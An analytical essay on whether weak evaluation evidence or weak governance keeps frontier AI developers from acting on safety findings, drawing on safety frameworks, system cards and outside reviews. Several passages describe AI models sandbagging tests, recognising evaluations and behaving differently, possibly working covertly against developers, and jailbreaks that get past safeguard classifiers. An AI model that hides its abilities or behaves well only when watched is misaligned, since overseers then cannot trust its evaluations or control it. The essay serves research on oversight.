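# Whether better evaluation data or better governance drives AI developers to act on safety findings

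## How a safety finding reaches a decision, and what counts as acting on it

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models among the most capable yet built. They run safety evaluations before releasing a model, and often during training, to test what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A safety finding is a result from an evaluation, audit or incident review that bears on whether the model is safe to train, use or release.

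People who follow AI developers disagree about why safety findings do not change more decisions. Some think the evidence is too weak or unclear to justify a costly delay. Others blame the fact that developers face competition, have wide discretion, and are subject to few enforceable rules.

Many developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which state what they will do if tests give certain results. These frameworks usually center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company commits to strengthen its safeguards or stop. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes the same idea: companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each, and prepare to pause if those mitigations are not in place. Sixteen companies promised to write a framework at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024,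 and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight contain conditions for stopping development.

### What developers test

Capability evaluations measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biology tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts write the questions, some of which are about troubleshooting a laboratory process. Testers also check whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker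 might get around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave access to four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Apollo has a team of six and four months to check four claims, which the commentator Zvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

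In a safeguard evaluation, testers attack the protections around the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways past the classifiers. From April to September 2026, Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders in bug bounties, which pay people for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or exceed all the bounty participants combined, and in October Anthropic said it had met that goal.

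One model can produce an alarming capability score and a strong safeguard result in the same week. The decision depends on both.

### From score to signature

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, describes what happens when a new model scores high on the company's automated biology tests. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

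Before the test, staff chose an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The capability threshold is a description in words. "High" capability in biology means the model gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. "Critical" means it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the equipment. Developers can't test this directly by having novices build weapons with the model's help, so the score is a proxy that somebody has to interpret.

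That job falls to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Staff compile the scores, with any doubts about them, into a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". This may involve expert red-teaming (a simulated attack), a laboratory study, or work by a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The result can also be uncertain. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra, and it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements while testing continued, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential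 critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

If the group decides that the model has High capability, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified them. Staff therefore write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or calls for stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

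The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's decisions.

A finding can fail to influence the decision at several points in this process. The test may be a poor proxy, which leaves the group without firm evidence. Leadership can also accept the risk even when the score is clear. A failure in the group's own review is harder to classify as a problem of data or governance, because people who must weigh doubtful evidence also have room to weigh it the way their employer would like. OpenAI's text doesn't prove that this happens, but the process it describes means that complaints about bad data and bad incentives can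 refer to the same meeting.

Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still contains some. One covers AI systems that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel biological weapon. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it calls for strong written arguments that the risk is low. It assesses risk in recurring Risk Reports. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), under version 3.1 of the policy internal specialists draft a report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance,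 must also approve if the case relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers have already created. Samadi writes that Google DeepMind begins with early-warning tests and assesses the risk before and after mitigation. Once a model reaches what the company calls a Critical Capability Level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

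A safety finding can inform decisions other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, in which the company trains and tests models in sealed environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work, and from external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts. A developer may therefore disregard a finding when deploying a model internally but act on it when selling the model to the public.

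### What outsiders get to read

A system card accompanies the release of one model and gives test results and some of the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several models at once, along with the company's mitigations and its estimate of the overall risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier release. Under the framework, OpenAI discloses what it tested, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying, and the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

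Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most elaborate example of this form. Its part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is a chain of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The introduction covers two thresholds that Anthropic had updated since its previous report.

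Outside evaluators also publish findings, on negotiated terms. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Samadi worries that readers of system cards may see the outcome without all the evidence behind it. The same concern applies to these reports, and it matters to anyone trying to work out afterwards whether a finding made a difference.

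### Two claims about the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the factor that would change the outcome if it alone improved. The two camps disagree about which factor that is.

The information view is that findings fail to change decisions mainly because the evidence is weak or unclear. On this view, the same company would decide differently if it had better evidence, even if its rules and rivals stayed the same.

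The governance view is that findings fail to change decisions mainly because of the incentives and institutions around the people who decide. On this view, the same company with the same evidence would decide differently under different rules or competitive pressures.

Developers' own statements can be cited for both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,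 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into those that reflect a lack of scientific consensus, a clash with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what everyone already agrees on, which leaves room for both views.

A company may also need both clear evidence and a reason to act on it. If it has neither, improving only one changes nothing. Data and governance are then complements, because each makes the other more valuable. They are substitutes when more of one lowers the value of the other, as when a strict rule would hold a model back whatever a further test showed.

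"Governance" here covers three things that people often run together: a company's own rules, outside law, and competitive conditions.

A company writes its own rules and can rewrite them, including its framework, the powers of its committees, and who appoints whom. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from one critic, Nathan Calvin, who holds that version 3 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

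External legal requirements come from legislatures, regulators and courts. Examples include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice. OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with them.

No single party sets competitive conditions, which consist of what rivals are about to release and the customers, staff and investment a developer would lose by delaying. Anthropic cites these conditions as its reason for the rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this has not yet happened. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following"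 unilaterally.

A company's own rules, the law, and competition can all affect one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes new legislation that increasingly treats companies' frameworks as instruments of outside accountability, and California's act legally requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its own requirements, provided that it judges the overall risk not meaningfully higher, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. "Better governance" might therefore mean a stronger committee, a statute, or an agreement among rivals, and evidence that a statute works does not show that a stronger committee would.

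### The counterfactual test

A developer acts on a safety finding when the same people, at the same moment and with the same other information, would have made a different decision without it. A developer that announces a finding prominently but would have made the same decision anyway has not acted on it.

A developer can act on a finding by retraining the model to remove a behaviour, or by leaving the model alone and adding safeguards such as classifiers and monitoring. It can restrict access, for instance to customers whose identity it has checked. It can halt training, or delay or cancel a release; OpenAI says that it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It can also revise the threshold, or disclose the finding to the public or a government, which may change other people's decisions even if the developer's own plans stay the same. A count of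 findings "acted on" means little because it combines responses as different as a new filter, which takes some engineering time, and a halted training run, which can leave a data centre idle.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have decided without a safety finding. Outsiders have to infer it from dated plans, internal records and commitments made in advance. Capability thresholds are useful here because a company that has written down what it will do above a threshold has also revealed something about what it would do below it. Four hypothetical cases show how the test works and where it needs care.

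Suppose a developer learns in March that its model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. It postpones the April launch by eight weeks to build safeguards and gives safety as the reason. But the launch would have slipped six weeks anyway because the developer's new servers were late. The finding therefore accounts for the safeguards but only two weeks of the delay. If the safeguards had taken five weeks to build, the finding would account for none of the delay, though the developer would still have cited safety.

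Another company may already plan to launch with a classifier against biological misuse when its biology tests come back high. If the classifier ships, the company acted on this result by our criterion only if the result led it to make the classifier stricter or extend it to more products. It may well have acted on an earlier result. OpenAI's framework has the company start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination, so the finding that changed the decision may be a forecast or a score from the previous model. Judging only the last test before launch would make a company that prepares early look unresponsive.

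Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards at a score of 60, and its model scores 65. The company raises the threshold to 70 and releases the model on the original date with the original safeguards. It acted on the finding when it moved the threshold, which it would otherwise have left alone, but not when it released the model, because the release would have been the same without the evaluation. Whether a company acted on a finding therefore depends on which decision is meant, and acting on a finding doesn't make the decision a good one. Changing a threshold can be an honest correction, since a threshold that fits the danger badly will stop harmless models and let dangerous ones through. When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, it said the purpose was "to better track the threat model of concern". A fair check is whether the reasons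 for a change would persuade someone who didn't know which side of the threshold the current model was on.

The last company plans to limit its model to vetted customers because it cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a pathogen. It pays for a large, careful study, which finds that novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine. The company then opens the model to everyone. This release counts as acting on the finding, because without the study the company would have kept the limits.

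If the company had instead planned all along to open the model to everyone, the same reassuring study would have changed nothing, and the company would not have acted on it. It might still have stopped the release if the study had found a problem. Whether a company acted on a particular result is therefore a separate question from whether its way of making decisions would have led it to respond to a bad one. A developer that has released every model it tested may be ignoring its tests, or it may take them seriously and have had only good results so far.

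## The case that developers need better information

A developer may also release every model it tests because its results are too unclear to settle anything. The information view starts from this possibility. In steps, the argument is:

1. Delaying or restricting a model is costly, so a developer needs strong evidence before doing it.
2. Present evaluations seldom provide evidence that strong.
3. Developers would act on stronger evidence if they had it.
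4. Better evaluation is therefore the binding constraint.

Anthropic itself argued much of this case in February 2026, when it explained why it had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had hoped that a model passing a capability threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and rival companies. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where they had clearly approached some thresholds but nobody could say whether they had passed them. Anthropic wrote that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. It also attributed the rewrite to a political climate hostile to regulation and to requirements that a single company would struggle to meet.

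### How much evidence a delay needs

Weak evidence can be enough when the response is easy to carry out. Anthropic adopted a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, as a precaution while it was still unsure, and it says the cost to the company was reasonable. It expects higher levels to be much harder. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which considers it "currently not possible" to meet a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable cyber attackers. A company would want better evidence before trying to meet such a standard or taking a model off the market than before adding a filter.

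The premise is right about that, but it depends on companies being allowed to release a model when they are unsure. A company with an inconclusive report will release the model if the rule is to ship unless someone shows it to be dangerous, but will hold it back if the rule is to wait until someone shows it to be safe. Delay needs strong evidence only where release is the default, and a company or a legislature has to choose the default because no evaluation can settle what it should be.

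### What a test can show

When a model succeeds at a task in an evaluation, such as breaking into a computer system, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have used the model badly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper bound.

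Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools around a model that help it work through a task. It exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The original testers had failed to draw out capabilities it already had, which evaluators call under-elicitation.

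Developers have made the same mistake with their own models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 and its predecessor at 0.21. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests models from several companies, had already scored the predecessor at 0.51. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

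More effort would help with some of this. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could, in principle, assess whether people can misuse a current model, if the evaluators are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training, or by training a model on the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this standard.

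They see no comparable remedy for a model that might act against its developers. Such a model could use abilities that its testers never found. It could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can try to train sandbagging out, but only for abilities that people already understand well enough to provide examples of.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can serve as early warnings. Many frameworks rely on a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one and give the company time to prepare. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is long enough to run a test in between, and nobody can guarantee either.

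By 2026 developers had a further problem because their models were passing the tests. Many of these were rule-out tests, deliberately easier than the dangerous task. A developer can infer from a failure that the model couldn't do the dangerous task, but learns much less from a pass, because success at an easier task doesn't prove success at a harder one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model had roughly reached the scores the company had set for ruling out its next threshold in AI research. Anthropic therefore relied on a staff survey and on impressions of how the model handled long tasks. Under-elicitation also remained a problem, since an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test.

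The evidence on biological risk was also unclear. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than the previous model and still made errors that would have ruined the experiment. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but wrote that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and which abilities they would need. Even with better scores, the company would still have to guess how a score translates into deaths.

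The cybersecurity results in the same system card count against the information view. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each, and it performed too well on all of Anthropic's current cyber tests for them to remain useful. These results set a high minimum estimate of the model's cyber ability. But Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so no score, however clear, could have triggered a response the company had promised in advance. Anthropic said it would prioritise harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

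### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this recognition in openly available models. Recognition measurably affected safety results, but the six measures barely correlated with each other. A model that scores high on one may score low on another, so a developer can't use a single measure to correct all its results.

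The size of the effect is also uncertain. *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control robots, examined their written reasoning on hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes where it kept acting on new camera images. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

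This could mean that simulations make models look safer than they are, or that the most blatant hazards are the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. In one episode, the model noted in its reasoning that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then followed the instruction anyway. *SayDo* found no sign that awareness of being tested systematically influenced outcomes, but it could not settle the question for the GPT models, which rarely return their reasoning.

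This uncertainty matters for decisions about real models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR read the unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. Its main objection was that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios, including staged opportunities to misbehave, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6 but got no meaningful results because the model recognised its tests too often.

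METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer can get it only after releasing the model, too late to help decide whether to release it.

### Scores without an interpretation

Some weaknesses lie in how companies report their tests rather than in the tests themselves. In 2025 OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its model o3, which scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities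 in this area and gave scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its biology threshold without explaining which of its many tests it had based that decision on. Even readers who accept all the numbers in these reports can't tell whether they support the companies' conclusions.

Companies also often leave it unclear which version of a model they tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed the leading companies' disclosures about their 2024 models and found that the companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1, saying that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors.

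A decision-maker needs to know both whether a model has dangerous knowledge and how reliably it refuses to share it. If the model has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably, a company might safely offer it through a monitored service, though not publish its weights. If the model refuses unreliably but has no dangerous knowledge, the company can release it and fix the refusals before the next, more capable version. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, adds that even a very high refusal rate can be misleading, because the few answers that get through may be the ones an attacker needs.

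Companies now publish far more than they did in 2024, but METR still complained that Anthropic's sabotage report didn't indicate, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its conclusion. Developers can fix this without waiting for better science by writing down, before they run a test, which result would change their minds.

### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

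METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how these problems can combine in a single judgment. The section METR reviewed covers the risk that AI systems automate research and development, in AI or another science, with catastrophic results. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff members.

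The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards low estimates.

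Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

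METR also disputed the step from the survey to the conclusion. A model that ran every experiment and analysed every result could greatly accelerate AI research even if people still chose the direction. Ruling out full automation would therefore not rule out the danger. (METR later assessed this acceleration with access to Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's public August report had understated it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.)

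METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic may still have been right to release the model, but the review shows that a careful reader could not have determined this from the company's published argument.

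This supports the claim that present evidence is weak. But METR proposed simple fixes for the survey: more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic could have made all of them without any advance in the science of evaluation. METR's official review also came too late to influence the original decision to release Opus 4.6, because METR began it on 6 March, after the model's release, and delivered it on 27 April.

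### A careful trial with an unclear answer

A sceptic might say that developers should simply run better studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 people had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, where they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

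The main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial had little chance of detecting one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation with the standard formula suggests that a trial would need about 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

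Other results suggested some benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

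A developer could accurately cite the trial's main endpoint to justify releasing a model, or the top of the interval to justify holding it back. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Even with a much narrower interval, a company might therefore not have known what to do until someone decided how large an effect was too large.

Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. The pooled estimate makes very large average effects unlikely, but only for novices with four hours of training in using AI, and for models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Stronger models were already available when they published it in February 2026, and Anthropic, which supported the trial, gives this delay as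 one reason such evidence remains ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes comprehensive studies of this kind as rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics, and says it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Whether developers would act on clearer results

The weakest premise is that developers would act if the evidence were stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how protections against catastrophe can fail, points out that other priorities may override accurate results. A more cynical objection is that ambiguity suits a company that wants to release a model, because it doesn't need evidence that the model is safe if it can say that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

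Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can see that much of the ambiguity comes from its own choices. Developers choose how much to spend on testing, what answers a survey offers, and what to do when a model reaches a score they had set in advance. When Opus 4.6 reached such scores, Anthropic turned to softer evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi objects that if a model aces every test for a property, the company should either presume the model has that property or admit that it needed better tests. Following up only with employees who gave worrying answers also makes the final result more reassuring, whatever the intention. Anthropic's system card discloses that staff used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluations "under time pressure". Anthropic is at least partly responsible for that pressure because it sets its own launch dates.

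There are innocent explanations for all of this. Passing an easy test doesn't prove that a model can do something harder, and a person who misread a survey question should have a chance to correct the answer. Anthropic was also open about its uncertainty, and probably did more than it would have if it had only been looking for an excuse. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but still wrote the sabotage report so that it wouldn't have to rely on that judgment, and gave METR confidential material to use in criticising the report.

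Defenders of the information view argue more convincingly that clear results leave less room for excuses. Nobody can hold a company to a word as vague as "unlikely". But if a company has promised to delay a model that exceeds a certain score, and the model does, an employee, a director or a journalist can ask why the launch is going ahead. The dispute over the survey was somewhat similar. METR identified one missing answer that Anthropic had counted as negative, and expected the company to correct the public report. Demanding that correction was easier than establishing how much evidence the whole argument needed.

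Correcting a sentence is much cheaper than delaying a model, though, so the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a clear warning that was expensive to act on. The reply also depends on other people seeing the result and having some power over the company. If nobody outside the leadership knows the score, or those who know it can't penalize the company, the leadership can ignore a clear result as easily as a vague one. Better evidence and stronger governance would then be complements. The reviews and experiments above can't show how often this happens, because none of them compared a developer's response to a clear warning with its response to a vague one.

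### Whether better evaluation is the binding constraint

Even if developers would act on stronger evidence from evaluations, it can change a decision only if it arrives in time. For misuse, getting it in time is sometimes realistic. Companies could fund larger trials and give testers better tools and more weeks with a model before launch. But unless they waited for the trial to finish, they would still have to draw conclusions about a new model from people's experience with an older one, and whether they would be willing to wait is part of the dispute.

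Barnett and Thiergart expect that more thorough behavioural testing will never be enough for a model that might conceal its abilities or intentions. If they are right, the evidence that would justify a delay may not exist when the company has to decide, and the outcome will depend on what its rules require when it is unsure. They suggest treating a bad result as the developer's deadline for acting, so some precautions have to come before it.

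Lack of knowledge is also a poor explanation for the failures that are easiest to fix. Companies already know how to name a decisive result in advance, test a model with and without its safeguards, and let employees answer "less than 1%". If they don't do these things, someone has to give them a reason to. The case for better information is most convincing when the obstacle is scientific, such as measuring how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, and when decision-makers have not already settled on a launch.

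## The case that incentives and institutions decide

The governance view starts with a developer that has good evidence of danger and still has reasons to launch. It makes four claims:

1. A developer pays for a delay itself, but bears only part of the harm if its model is dangerous.
2. It writes and interprets its own thresholds, and can change them.
3. Its rivals gain when it waits.
4. It therefore discounts findings that call for costly action, however good the evidence is.

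The first three claims describe the developer's situation, and could all be true even if its staff care a great deal about safety. The fourth predicts what the developer will do, and needs its own evidence.

### Who pays for a delay

A developer that postpones a launch loses sales, and may lose staff and investors to companies that didn't wait. If it launches a model that helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who never used the model. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and they expect companies to take too little care when other people suffer the damage.

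A developer also has to satisfy its funders. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that they expected investors and suppliers of computing power to stop paying for billion-dollar training runs if safety commitments cut into their returns. Even a company that began with a concern for safety would then have to behave much like any other to stay at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges some of this tension in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it writes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

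Developers face consequences for some of the harm they cause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, and a US Commerce Department order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. A company has good reason to avoid harms that a court can trace to its product or that an official is likely to notice.

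These pressures are weaker for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks mainly address. A company can't lose more than it is worth, even if a disaster does more damage than that. Its leaders would live through the disaster too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the harm. The fines for breaking a published framework are also small. California's act caps them at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue, as Gallagher points out, was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

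### What companies promise in writing

The text of the frameworks shows how much discretion developers keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Saying that the company "will" do something scores higher than saying that it "may". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more reviewed all the scores.

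Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. These totals say little by themselves, because the criteria describe an ideal that older industries took decades to approach. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing text for every criterion. It would get 51%, and the gap between that and the median varies a lot by area:

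| Area | Median company | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may exist because developers haven't adopted practices that already exist, while scores on risk analysis may be low because the methods haven't been invented yet. If so, each side of the debate is right about part of the problem. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI developer could appoint a risk officer without any advance in evaluation. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit.

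Some of the weakness in risk analysis may also come from reluctance. The criteria include a statement of how much risk the company will accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Proving that a model stays within such a limit may be beyond present methods, but writing the limit down is easy, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. If a company publishes a limit, others can say when the company has exceeded it.

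Nine of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% on explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks are vaguer about stopping. Companies tend to write that they "may consider" a pause, and final authority usually rests with executives. None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Companies have also rewritten their safety commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outsiders unredacted publications. Google DeepMind's second framework said the company would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. The third says the company may update them if it thinks this is necessary. Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something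 or wanted more discretion. A policy about a fast-changing technology probably should change often, so frequent revision isn't in itself a sign of weakening. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0.

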